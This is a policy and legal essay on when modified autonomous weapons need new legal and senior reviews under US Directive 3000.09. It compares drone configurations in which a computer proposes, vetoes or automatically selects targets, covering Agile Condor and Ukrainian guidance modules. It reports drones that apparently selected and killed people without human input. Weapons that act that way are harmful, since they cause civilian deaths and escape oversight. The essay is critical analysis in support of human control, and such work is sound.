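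A dangerous change may also not show up in a matrix of yes and no answers. Suppose the aircraft is allowed to go from tracking to engaging once its recognition program is 95% confident that the target is a tank, and an update lowers this to 80%. The update adds no state and changes no cell in the table, but the aircraft will attack targets that are less certain to be tanks. The update would still need testing as a change to the system. Whether it also counts as a "revised" operating state, and so could get additional tests, depends on whether the engineers treat the confidence level as part of the state.

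The Congressional Research Service supports a broad reading. It summarizes the policy as requiring new testing after any change to the operating state, for example through machine learning. Taken literally, this is too broad, because the aircraft changes its operating state every time it finds a tank. But the machine learning example suggests that a state can count as revised when the underlying software behaves differently, even if the state's name stays the same.

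### Five changes to one weapon

Suppose the Pentagon's senior officials approved this aircraft to search open desert for tanks and attack them without further intervention by an operator. The table applies the 2023 text to five later changes. The answers are inferences from the text's wording, not official rulings.

| Change | Legal review | Testing | New senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement camera | Yes | Yes, with more if it alters searching or tracking | Unclear, since sensors are not a listed factor |
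| Security patch | Yes, read literally | Yes, usually a check of safety features | No |
| Larger target library | Yes | Yes, probably including searching and tracking | Yes, if the new targets are different enough |
| New radio link | Yes | Yes, with more if it alters what happens when contact fails | Unclear, since links are not a listed factor |
| Move from desert to city, same equipment | Not expressly | Yes, if monitoring shows a need | Probably |

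A camera change can be hard to classify under the directive's five factors. A thermal camera that lets the aircraft hunt at night plausibly changes the intended environment. It also changes the expected countermeasures, because an enemy would now build decoys that give off heat. If engineers adapt the recognition program to the new images, the algorithms change as well. If the supplier instead replaces a discontinued camera with a similar one and the software stays the same, none of the five factors has formally changed. The images may still differ enough for the program to confuse a water tanker with a tank, and only testing would reveal this. The directive would be clearer if it listed sensors among the factors.

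It is unclear whether the security patch needs a new legal review. A patch that closes a hole in the encryption software is a modification in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't change the aircraft's missions or targets. The case for a new senior review is weak, because the patch brings the aircraft closer to the secure system that the officials thought they were approving. The argument for one is that the patch shows a change in expected countermeasures, since somebody must have found a way in. The patch still needs the safety check, because security software can slow down other programs on the same processor.

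Whether a change to the target library reopens an approval depends on how the officials worded it. A newly introduced model of tank is arguably within the scope of an approval for attacks on "armoured vehicles", but outside one that lists eleven specific models. Adding pickup trucks would be a substantial difference under either wording, because the aircraft would need some way to distinguish enemy trucks from those driven by civilians.

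A new radio may add operating states, such as the holding state described above. The directive separately requires tests of whether outsiders can interfere with a weapon. The senior review clause does not mention control links, but a longer-range radio could indirectly affect one of the five factors by letting the aircraft operate in a new environment or exposing it to different jammers. A radio that does the same job as the one it replaces probably needs only a legal review and testing.

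Unlike the patch, the move to the city changes nothing in the weapon, but it sharply raises the risk to civilians. An approval for open desert should not cover a city. The clause on repeated senior reviews lists the operational environment as a factor. A lawyer could argue that the clause does not apply here, because it covers "modified versions" of approved weapons and the aircraft's hardware and software are the same. But that reading would defeat the purpose of listing the environment. It is also hard to reconcile with the rules that an earlier approval removes the need for a senior review only if it covers the weapon, and that commanders must use weapons consistently with their testing and approval.

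The directive's rule on legal reviews has a wider gap. It refers to acquisition, procurement and modification, but not to moving a weapon from the desert to a city. Commanders should go back to the lawyers if the approval was limited to the desert, but if the lawyers recorded no limit, the directive does not expressly require commanders to consult them.

### Exempt weapons

Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

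- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks.

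The last three groups may engage only equipment, not people. All four still need legal reviews and testing. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. This record should be made before formal development and again before fielding.

A modification can end a weapon's exemption from senior review. Suppose a ship has a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while its crew supervises. If an update lets the gun select swimmers as targets, the gun needs a senior review for the first time because it no longer engages only equipment.

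The 2012 text required a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform to be designed so that it would not select and engage new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 version dropped that rule, and the exemption now depends on whether the weapon has a mode intended to work autonomously. A drone designed to switch to choosing its own targets when it loses contact has such a mode, so it loses the exemption. A software fault that causes the same behaviour does not count as such a mode. The general duties to test weapons and minimise failures still apply in that case, but the older rule was more useful to a reviewer assessing a new radio.

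An update may install an autonomous mode that the armed forces do not plan to switch on. The main text of the directive requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but its flow chart exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. The main text is the better guide, because someone could later activate the dormant mode by changing the settings.

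### Changes made in the field

Combatant commanders are the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations. Under both versions of the directive, they must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions unless the senior officials specifically approve. Even during a campaign, commanders therefore cannot activate a dormant autonomous mode on their own authority, but they can request approval or ask a senior official to seek a waiver.

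Army Regulation 27-53, on legal reviews of weapons, addresses modifications by soldiers, whereas the limit in Directive 3000.09 is addressed to top commanders. American policy generally forbids unauthorised modifications, as the Lieber Institute commentary noted. A soldier who fits a shop-bought camera to an autonomous aircraft would therefore need permission, and the directive's rule on modifications would also call for a legal review. The Army reissued its regulation in 2019, so its lawyers may no longer use the narrow definition of a weapon that Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded in 2017.

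Some changes happen outside the weapon. An enemy may build better decoys, or refugees may move into an area that used to be empty. The 2023 directive requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in its design or environment that call for more testing. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that somebody is monitoring the environment, the data the weapon receives and how forces use the weapon. The 2012 version had no comparable duty.

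This is an improvement, but the monitoring duty leads only to more testing or to measures against failures. The directive does not require the people who notice a change to tell the lawyers. If new decoys doubled a weapon's error rate, engineers could retest it and issue new instructions while the legal review still relied on the old figure. A simple remedy would be to send the lawyers the new results whenever monitoring leads to more testing.

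### Reprogramming quickly and testing again

For weapons with AI, the directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that trials have shown reprogramming to be fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. But each correction is itself a change, so it needs a legal review and new tests.

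If the aircraft begins to mistake fuel lorries for tanks, engineers might write a correction in two days but need three weeks to test it. The commander could keep flying the faulty version, ground the aircraft or use the corrected version before testing is complete. The directive has no deadline for the tests and no rule for what to do until they finish. Its duty to minimise the consequences of failures favours grounding the aircraft, or at least keeping it away from roads. The directive also requires automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. These can shorten the wait, but a simulation helps only if it reproduces the lorries well enough to trigger the fault.

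Gallego worries that the 2026 revision will resolve this conflict in favour of speed. In the letter, the senator cites the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks what would offset the risk if the new text shortens testing. Gallego fears that hastily fielded weapons could hit American or allied troops, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to make the host country withdraw permission for American bases. Gallego wrote the letter before the revised text existed, so it is not evidence that the revision shortened any tests.

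### The urgent-need waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the officials who conduct senior reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. The 2012 text expressly said that this waiver did not cover the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 text omits that exclusion, so at first sight it seems to allow the legal review to be waived too.

The 2023 waiver appears to leave the requirements for legal review and testing in place, because it covers only the section on senior reviews and the paragraph that requires them. It can, however, remove senior officials' duty to verify that the lawyers have finished their review. This check may be the most important safeguard in an emergency, because without it the service under pressure to field the weapon would have to confirm its own compliance. The Pentagon could remove doubt about the waiver's scope by restoring the 2012 wording.

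The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the act, as summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days, giving the reasons for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice may include a classified annex. Because the notice comes after the waiver, a weapon could be in use for weeks before the committees hear of it.

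### Has any weapon gone through senior review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. The publication saw two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need a review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The exemptions make the first explanation plausible, since they cover the semi-autonomous and defensive weapons that were most common at the time.

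Officials have disclosed little since then. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported that it was still unclear whether any weapon had gone through the process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss specific weapons, even as it prepared to field thousands of cheap drones under a programme called Replicator. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

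The number of senior reviews may no longer be zero. The 2019 statement is old, and the Pentagon would probably not disclose later reviews of classified programmes. It must now report to Congress every year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so the defence committees should know more than the public.

The lack of public information matters particularly for modified weapons. A repeated senior review requires an approved weapon to compare the new version with, and no such pair is publicly known. The directive's overall approach changed little when it was revised in January 2023, and the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. The revision did add a clause on repeated senior reviews, an express duty of legal review for modifications and a monitoring duty, but no public case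 shows how any of these works.

### What "substantially" means

The directive's glossary explains operating states and transition matrices, but not "substantially". The services initially decide whether to submit a modified weapon for another senior review. A Pentagon-wide working group can advise them, but only if they request it. So the people who want to field an upgrade can conclude that it makes no substantial difference, and nobody outside the service has to check. The duty to keep a written record covers decisions that a weapon belongs to an exempt group, but not decisions that an earlier approval still covers it.

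There is a good case for leaving the meaning of the word to judgement. The five factors have no common unit, and a number that suits one weapon would be wrong for another. Doubling a target library from ten tank models to twenty may matter less than adding a single type of van. A fixed percentage would also tempt contractors to keep each update just below it. The Pentagon has defended another vague term in the directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", on similar grounds. A 2018 government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. Liang considers the lack of a clear definition for that phrase a weakness.

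The argument for judgement is convincing as a case against a single number for all weapons, but it does not justify letting services exercise that judgement without recording or sharing their reasons. A short written explanation for each upgrade would take little effort and would let the senior officials see whether two services treat similar changes alike.

"Substantially" is also less vague than critics might claim, because the rest of the sentence refers to the scope of the earlier approval. It makes more sense to treat a difference as substantial when it takes the weapon outside what the officials approved than to read the sentence as setting two separate tests, under which a weapon slightly outside its approved scope would need no new review. The directive waives the review only for weapons that an earlier approval covers, and a weapon outside the scope is not covered.

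Whether an upgrade reopens an approval depends largely on how precisely the senior officials wrote it. If the approval specifies tanks, open desert, a particular version of the recognition program and a maximum error rate, an engineer can usually tell when an upgrade goes beyond it. But if the wording is only "an autonomous attack aircraft", almost no upgrade goes beyond it. The military services have an incentive to ask for broad wording because it spares them later reviews. The senior officials can refuse it, and the best time to do so is before the first approval, when the service still needs their signatures.

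In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, according to Liang, would write the existing review process into law and require records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help officials notice when a fielded weapon no longer performs as it did in its trials. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive but leave it more freedom over the contents. When Liang wrote that summer, it was unclear whether Congress would pass the Senate committee's provisions.

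## An armed drone that takes its targets from a separate computer

The armed drone's owners have now connected it to a separate computer that finds targets in the camera's video. Whether the old approval still covers the drone depends mainly on how much of the operator's work the computer has taken over.

### The drone and its controller

The legal scholar Tim McFarland distinguishes between the equipment under control and the controller. In a heating system, for example, the boiler is the equipment. The controller might be a person who reads a thermometer and turns the boiler on, or a thermostat. Replacing the person with a thermostat doesn't change the boiler, but the house may be hotter or colder.

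The airframe, camera and missiles are the drone's equipment, and until now the operator has been its controller. The new computer takes over some or all of the operator's role, so it is part of the controller whether it is in a pod under the wing, in a lorry near the front or in a building on another continent. Its location does affect how easily an enemy can cut it off.

McFarland also argues that autonomy is a relation between a machine and its operator. If so, an engineer could tell how autonomous the drone is only by finding out where its commands come from and which decisions the operator has kept, not by taking it apart. The same drone could have an operator choosing its targets in the morning and a computer choosing them in the afternoon.

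This explains why inspecting the drone is not enough. Reviewers need to know how often the computer misidentifies targets, as well as which decisions it takes over from the operator. Two computers could take over the same decisions, and one might mistake ambulances for troop carriers ten times as often as the other.

### From the camera to the missile

In every attack by this drone, the camera films the ground, a person or a computer identifies an object in the video and selects it as a target, a release command travels over the control link, and the drone fires. The four configurations below differ only in the steps between filming and firing. In each example, a grey lorry is standing beside a farmhouse.

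In the manual configuration, the operator watches the video, notices the lorry, zooms in and sees soldiers unloading shells. The operator checks the farmyard for civilians, selects the lorry and sends the release command.

In the proposal configuration, the video also goes to the computer, which draws a box around the lorry and labels it "military, 91%". The operator decides whether to select the lorry, and only the operator can send the release command.

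In the veto configuration, the computer selects the lorry and starts a 20-second countdown. The operator can cancel the attack during the countdown. Otherwise the computer sends the release command.

In the automatic configuration, the computer sends the release command as soon as its confidence passes a set level. The operator launched the drone and may have drawn the search area on a map, but might learn about the lorry only after the missile has hit it.

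| | Manual | Proposal | Veto | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the lorry? | Operator | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Who selects it as a target? | Operator | Operator | Computer | Computer |
| Who sends the release command? | Operator | Operator | Computer | Computer |
| What happens if the operator does nothing? | No attack | No attack | Attack | Attack |

The drone receives the same kind of message every time, with coordinates, a code to prove that the message is genuine and an order to fire. Trials of the drone alone would therefore give identical results in all four configurations.

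The proposal and veto configurations can differ in a single setting, which determines what happens when the operator does not respond. Jamming makes this setting more important. If the computer is on the drone and the enemy jams the radio, a drone in the proposal configuration cannot attack, because no release command can arrive. In the veto configuration, the countdown continues and the operator can no longer cancel it, so the drone is in effect automatic. Designers can prevent this by making a lost connection cancel the attack. A reviewer who reads only that "an operator can veto each attack" would not know whether the designers had done this.

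### The drone, the computer or both

A review of the drone alone would cover the missile's accuracy and the injuries it causes but miss the only thing that has changed. Reviewing only the computer would show how often its program misidentifies vehicles in test videos, but the error rate in use and the harm from each error also depend on the rest of the weapon. A program that works well with a sharp camera may fail with a blurred one. If it places a target ten metres from the real one, a small missile might hit only an empty field, while a large bomb would also destroy a nearby farmhouse.

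The review therefore has to cover the drone and the computer together, along with the link between them and the procedure that gives the operator a role. The UK Ministry of Defence's practice of reviewing data links and target-processing software is consistent with this approach. Under the older US Army definition, a lawyer could have left the computer out of the review.

The limits of the combination are harder to define. The computer might draw on a database of known enemy vehicles, which draws on satellite pictures and intercepted radio calls. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System works on roughly this scale. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a 2026 commentary, it connects operators with sensor feeds, platforms and algorithms and is not limited to any specific hardware or software. A reviewer could not realistically trace every input to its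 source.

One workable boundary includes any component if changing it could alter what the drone attacks, or when, before a person has independently checked the result. The recognition program would be inside it in any configuration that uses the program to select targets. A map that marks hospitals would also be inside if the computer relies on it to avoid them, because the drone could fire a missile at a new clinic that an outdated map doesn't show. A weather service that only helps the crew plan flights would be outside.

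Under this test, what counts as part of the weapon depends on the configuration. In the manual configuration, an operator who sees the lorry and the shells can catch an error in the database. In the automatic configuration nobody can, so the database becomes part of the weapon under review even if its contents have not changed.

If one computer serves five types of drone, this approach produces five combinations to review. Reviewers could reuse much of the evidence about the program where the cameras and flying heights are similar. They would still need to check each link and each operator's role, because a setting that is safe on one drone may have a different default on another.

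### Three arguments against a re-review

The drone's owners might say that it needs no re-review because it is unchanged. Much of the old evidence does remain valid. The missile causes the same wounds, so nobody needs to repeat the medical studies. The owners could add that armed forces replace drone operators all the time without a legal review, and that replacing an operator with a computer is no different.

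But the first reviewers approved a drone with a trained person choosing its targets. They had no reason to test each operator, because armed forces have separate systems of training, supervision and discipline for people. A computer is equipment, which weapons reviews are meant to examine. A program that confuses milk tankers with fuel tankers will also repeat the mistake on every drone that runs it, whereas an operator makes it on one drone at a time. So the argument is a good reason not to repeat the missile trials, but it doesn't show that the old approval covers the new way of choosing targets.

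The owners might also say that the computer is not a weapon, because it injures nobody and the same program could search for lost hikers. If every computer that informs an attack were a weapon, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts and spreadsheets. Biller and Schmitt's argument about the truck with a rocket launcher partly supports this view, because a general-purpose computer, like the truck, was not designed for attacks.

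The drone was already a weapon, even if the computer is not one, and connecting the two changed how the drone gets its targets. The computer is plausibly also a means of warfare under Article 36, since choosing targets for missiles contributes directly to offensive capability. A boundary like the one above would exclude most spreadsheets, though the worry about them is reasonable. The argument does work for an unarmed surveillance drone that carries the same computer and sends its pictures to analysts who study them the next day.

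In the proposal configuration, the owners have a better argument against another review, because a person still approves every attack. Drone operators have always relied on other people's reports. A soldier on a hill may radio that a lorry is carrying shells, and nobody reviews the drone again when a new soldier takes over. The computer could be treated as one more observer, since the same person still makes the legal decision.

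This is fairly convincing if the operator sees the same video as before, for as long as before, and the computer only adds a box. A short legal check might then be enough. But armed forces often want such a computer because nobody has time to watch all the video, so the operator may see only the images it forwards. That operator can reject a bad proposal but can't notice what the computer left out, such as video of children playing behind the farmhouse. The operator can ask a soldier on a hill how close the nearest house is, but may have no way to get that answer from the computer.

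Trials are needed to measure how often operators catch bad proposals, since people can rely too much on a machine that is usually right. Without those results, reviewers cannot assume that the operator's approval gives the same protection as the operator's own search did.

The argument is much weaker for the veto configuration, because an operator who does nothing for 20 seconds may have approved the attack or may have been looking at another screen. In the automatic configuration, the argument can't be made unless launching the drone counts as approving every attack that follows.

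### Targeting law becomes part of the review

Three rules of targeting law matter most here. Distinction limits attacks to military targets. Proportionality forbids civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires steps such as checking the target and cancelling an unlawful attack.

Reviewers of the original drone could leave most of this to the operator, who would know the facts at the time. In the veto and automatic configurations, programmers decide months in advance how the weapon will respond to those facts, and the operator may have a few seconds to object, or none. The review may therefore be a lawyer's last chance to examine how the weapon selects targets before it does so hundreds of times.

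For distinction, reviewers need error rates, and they need to know where the drone will fly. Suppose the program marks 95% of military vehicles as military, and also wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles. If *M* is the number of military vehicles in the area and *C* the number of civilian ones, the share of marked vehicles that are civilian is

0.02*C* / (0.95*M* + 0.02*C*).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 vehicles on each of two roads.

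| | Front-line road | Road through a town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 800 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles | 200 | 995 |
| Military vehicles marked | 760 | about 5 |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 4 | about 20 |
| Civilian share of marked vehicles | 0.5% | about 81% |

The program is equally accurate on both roads, yet four in five of the vehicles it marks in the town are civilian. An alert operator could reject most of those in the proposal configuration, but in the automatic configuration the drone would attack them all if it had enough missiles. Reviewers could reasonably approve the program as an aid to an operator on both roads but forbid its automatic use in the town.

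An average error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. In a 2023 submission to the Geneva talks, which JURIST quotes, the State of Palestine warned that a system might associate "all military-aged males with combatancy". For a drone that attacks people, reviewers would need separate results for civilian men of that age.

Proportionality is harder to put into a program. A computer might count the people near the lorry and estimate how far the blast will reach, but the military advantage of destroying the lorry depends on things that no camera shows, such as whether the enemy's guns are about to run out of shells. A commander could make part of this judgement beforehand, for instance by deciding that for the next two hours any ammunition lorry in a particular valley is worth attacking, provided that nobody else is within 200 metres. Reviewers can check whether the computer reliably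 keeps to these conditions, but not whether the lorry will still be worth attacking after the battle has changed, so an approval should limit how long the commander's judgement stays valid.

Reviewing precautions includes examining what happens after the computer has selected a target. If a bus pulls up beside the lorry during the veto countdown, an operator who is watching can cancel the attack. An automatic drone needs software that keeps monitoring the area, detects the bus and stops the attack. Reviewers can ask for trials in which a bus arrives after the target has been selected.

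Lawyers disagree about how much of this a state may hand over to a computer. McFarland, as quoted by JURIST, finds no rules in the law of war that "necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines". The chair of the Geneva expert group wrote in April 2026 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for compliance with international law. These positions are compatible if the limits a commander sets before launch count as human judgement. The disagreement is largely about how close to the attack that judgement must be made.

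The chair's April text also called for a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate and control, mission parameters that the system cannot significantly modify, timely deactivation and a defined perimeter. Reviewers could make most of these conditions of approval. An automatic drone could in principle meet them all. The JURIST commentary goes further and calls for direct human control throughout, which would rule out the automatic configuration and probably the veto configuration. Its main reason is the risk of biased training data. That risk is a strong reason to test for bias, but a person in direct control may also accept a biased proposal.

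If the review covers targeting law, a commander might treat the lawyers' approval as permission to attack anything the computer selects. An approval that sets out error rates and conditions of use makes this less likely than one that gives only a yes or no. The commander still has to apply the law to each attack as far as the configuration allows, including by deciding not to launch.

### The four configurations under American policy

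Under Directive 3000.09, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon when the computer takes over target selection, even if the operator keeps a veto. The table applies the directive's 2023 text and assumes that the drone attacks vehicles away from any base or ship.

| Configuration | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Proposal | Semi-autonomous, if the operator keeps control of selection | No |
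| Veto | Autonomous and operator-supervised | Yes |
| Automatic | Autonomous | Yes |

Changing from the manual configuration to any of the others is a modification, so it needs a legal review and testing. Whether it also needs senior review depends on who selects the target. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and time the shot, as long as the operator controls which targets it engages.

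The directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a message from the computer cannot count as a selection by an operator. Under the directive's definition of a target group, an operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but a particular model of tank is too general. Someone who tells the computer to attack any tank of that model in the valley has not selected the targets, so the drone is autonomous.

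If the computer in the proposal configuration lists forty vehicles and the operator presses "approve all" after three seconds, the operator has formally selected forty individual targets. The directive separately requires designs that allow appropriate human judgement, and such an approval would be hard to defend under that rule. But no senior official would examine the design, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. In that review, officials must also verify before development that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to civilians and other non-targets, so a drone in the proposal configuration never gets that check.

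The directive's exclusions for unarmed platforms and for systems that are not weapon systems could create a larger gap. If one office owns the drone and another owns the computer, the first could say that it has changed nothing and the second that it does not make weapons. If both were right, the Pentagon could assemble an autonomous weapon without anyone having to submit it for senior review.

The better reading is that the drone and the computer together are a modified version of a non-autonomous weapon, which needs its first senior review unless an exemption applies. The directive's definitions support this reading because they classify a weapon system by what it can do once someone has activated it, and they list acquiring, tracking and identifying targets among its functions. A computer that does these things for an armed drone is therefore performing functions of the weapon system,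 even if it is not on the drone.

This reading is not certain, because the directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system". CSIS's proposal to add targeting software to the definition of an autonomous weapon system also suggests that the current wording is ambiguous. The Pentagon could remove the doubt by making the drone's owner responsible for submitting the drone and any new source of targets for review together whenever that source can trigger the drone's weapons.

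The veto configuration can be exempt from senior review in some defensive roles. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which JURIST describes as detecting and tracking aerial threats such as drones and automatically aiming firearms at them. A gun that also selected and fired at incoming drones by itself could be exempt if it defended a base and its crew could stop it in time. The exemption would not cover the same computer on a drone that searches for and attacks lorries.

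### Agile Condor

The closest American match to the drone in this example is a Reaper carrying a pod called Agile Condor. The Reaper is a large remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles, and the pod contains a computer that searches for targets. The defence contractor SRC developed the pod for the Air Force Research Laboratory and delivered the first one in 2016, according to The War Zone. In September 2020 the Reaper's manufacturer, GA-ASI, announced that it had flown the pod on a Reaper in North Dakota (GA-ASI, 2020).

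The pod uses the Reaper's own camera and radar. Its machine-learning software detects, identifies and tracks objects, and nominates some of them as targets. SRC wanted to save bandwidth, because the Reaper's sensors collect more data than the aircraft can send home. The pod forwards what its software flags as interesting and discards the rest. On this description, the Reaper with its pod is in the proposal configuration. The War Zone reported in 2020 that a person would still decide whether to strike, and that the Air Force insisted on this.

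The discarded data would be a good reason for a new legal review if the Air Force used the pod to support strikes. A lack of bandwidth already limited what analysts saw before the pod, so the pod may well give them more useful images. But a program that picks out missile launchers might discard footage of a street full of pedestrians. Reviewers would need to know whether an operator can call up the surrounding video before approving an attack.

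Colonel Brad Boyd of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center told reporters that the pod would also let a Reaper that lost contact with its ground station keep watching its targets until contact was restored, instead of returning to base (Aviation Today, 2020). He did not mention firing. To attack while out of contact, the aircraft would need a different configuration, in which the pod or another onboard computer could send the release command.

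Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars UK called the pod "a significant step towards the development of an autonomous weapon system", according to Peace News. This is fair on technical grounds, because a computer that can nominate a target supplies most of what the veto configuration needs. But the public accounts don't show that the Air Force connected the pod to weapons release.

The pod's contents can also change while its shell stays the same. Janes describes a series of compartments that can hold different commercial computers, graphics processors and storage devices. An approval for "a Reaper with Agile Condor" would therefore be too vague unless it also named the hardware and the software version.

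None of these accounts mentions a legal review. That is only weak evidence that none took place, since governments usually keep reviews confidential and Boyd said the next year's tests would be classified. Little is public about what happened to the pod later. It flew under the 2012 directive, which lacked the 2023 text's explicit duty to review modifications. That duty would clearly cover a Reaper carrying missiles. The same Reaper carrying the pod but no weapons might fall under the exclusion for unarmed platforms.

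### Guidance computers on Ukrainian drones

Agile Condor helps find targets, while most of the computers that Ukrainian companies add to small attack drones take over after a person has chosen the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes them as compact chips with software, and sometimes cameras, that fit many kinds of drone. Their main purpose is to defeat jamming. A drone that a pilot steers by video usually crashes if it loses its signal near the target, but with an onboard computer it can finish the attack.

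One of the best-documented examples is TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The operator finds a target and locks the camera onto it, then the computer flies the last stretch. The manufacturer Vyriy added the module to its existing Vyriy-10 drone after several months of trials at the front, according to Defence Matters' *Ukraine’s low-cost ‘fire-and-forget’ kit brings autonomy to the FPV battlefield*. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that Ukrainian forces could order it on another mass-produced drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance. A person still picks every target, so these drones are in the manual configuration with an automatic final approach.

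The change still matters legally, because it affects the operator's ability to call off an attack. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported early on that TFL-1 took over for about the last 500 metres. The 2026 version on the Kolibri locks on from up to 1,000 metres, including onto vehicles moving at 80 km/h. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, and in that time such a vehicle could drive 800 metres, perhaps into a village. If jamming has cut the link, the operator cannot stop the attack. A reviewer who approved the shorter distance should review the weapon again for the longer one, and check what the drone does if it loses sight of its target and sees a similar vehicle nearby.

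The module can also change after delivery. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* describes over-the-air updates, which can alter a drone without a return to the workshop. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that TFL-1 has three modes, including a neural-network mode for armoured targets. An approval based on trials of one mode would not automatically cover the others.

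These computers have spread quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024 definitely had AI guidance. By July 2026, DroneXL reported, Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. The Kolibri has passed certification and TFL-1 has a NATO catalogue code, but neither the certification nor the code is a legal review. The published accounts mention no review under Article 36, although a confidential one may exist.

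Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) lists five stages that The Fourth Law plans for its technology. The first is guidance on the final approach, and the third is "target detection and engagement". An update that took an existing drone from the first stage to the third could move it from the manual configuration to the automatic one without changing the airframe, camera or warhead. That would change the drone's function, capability and performance, so it would meet nearly every published threshold for a re-review.

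Ukrainian forces may already have tried something like this. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten drones had taken part in a test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones were switched to "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked Russian soldiers without any human input. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports at least two deaths. If the account is accurate, a mode change alone put these drones into the automatic configuration.

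The account comes from one person in the drone industry, and Ukraine has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the state's sale of TFL-1 drones to its units. The prohibition makes more sense if it applies to choosing the target rather than flying toward it.

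The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Drawing on the New York Times, Staples (2026) reports in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that Ukrainian investigators found a consumer-grade Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna in the wreckage. Somebody had sent the drone to a petrol station, where its computer picked out propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and exploded.

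Whether the drone was fully autonomous, as news reports called it, depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the computer chose only where to hit it. If the target was the tanks, the computer selected them. In either case, a reviewer would have to ask about the lack of an antenna, which meant that nobody could cancel the attack when civilians came near.

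It is not publicly known whether Russia reviewed the drone. Investigators had to use the parts that survived the explosion to work out how much control a person had. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Reviewers who approve such a weapon could require it to send a record of each target selection while it still has a connection, or to store one in a part that is likely to survive.

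## How a technical change alters human control

An update can reduce an operator's control over a weapon without changing the operator's authority over it. In the drone's proposal configuration, for example, the computer suggests targets and the operator approves each one. An update can leave the operator less time for each decision, put less information on the screen, make silence count as approval, or change what the drone does when it loses its link to the operator. The operator is still involved in all four cases, so a re-review that checked only for human involvement would miss the loss of control.

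### Less time for each decision

Suppose two operators share the proposals from several drones. At 30 proposals an hour, each operator handles 15 and has four minutes per proposal. Then an update lets the program scan a wider strip of ground, and the number rises to 90 an hour. Each operator now handles 45 and has 80 seconds per proposal.

The time for careful checking shrinks even faster. If it takes 50 seconds to load the video and find the place on the map, the operator used to have 190 seconds left to look for civilians and now has 30. Proposals also bunch together, since a drone may cross empty fields for half an hour and then reach a convoy. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper, warns that a pilot supervising drones in combat might overlook one civilian aircraft in a rapidly supplied list of targets. A software update adds no operators, and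 restoring the four minutes would take six instead of two.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical experiment on AI advice and time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate to help them. Half of the images had a time limit. In 7% of the aided judgements, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion from the AI.

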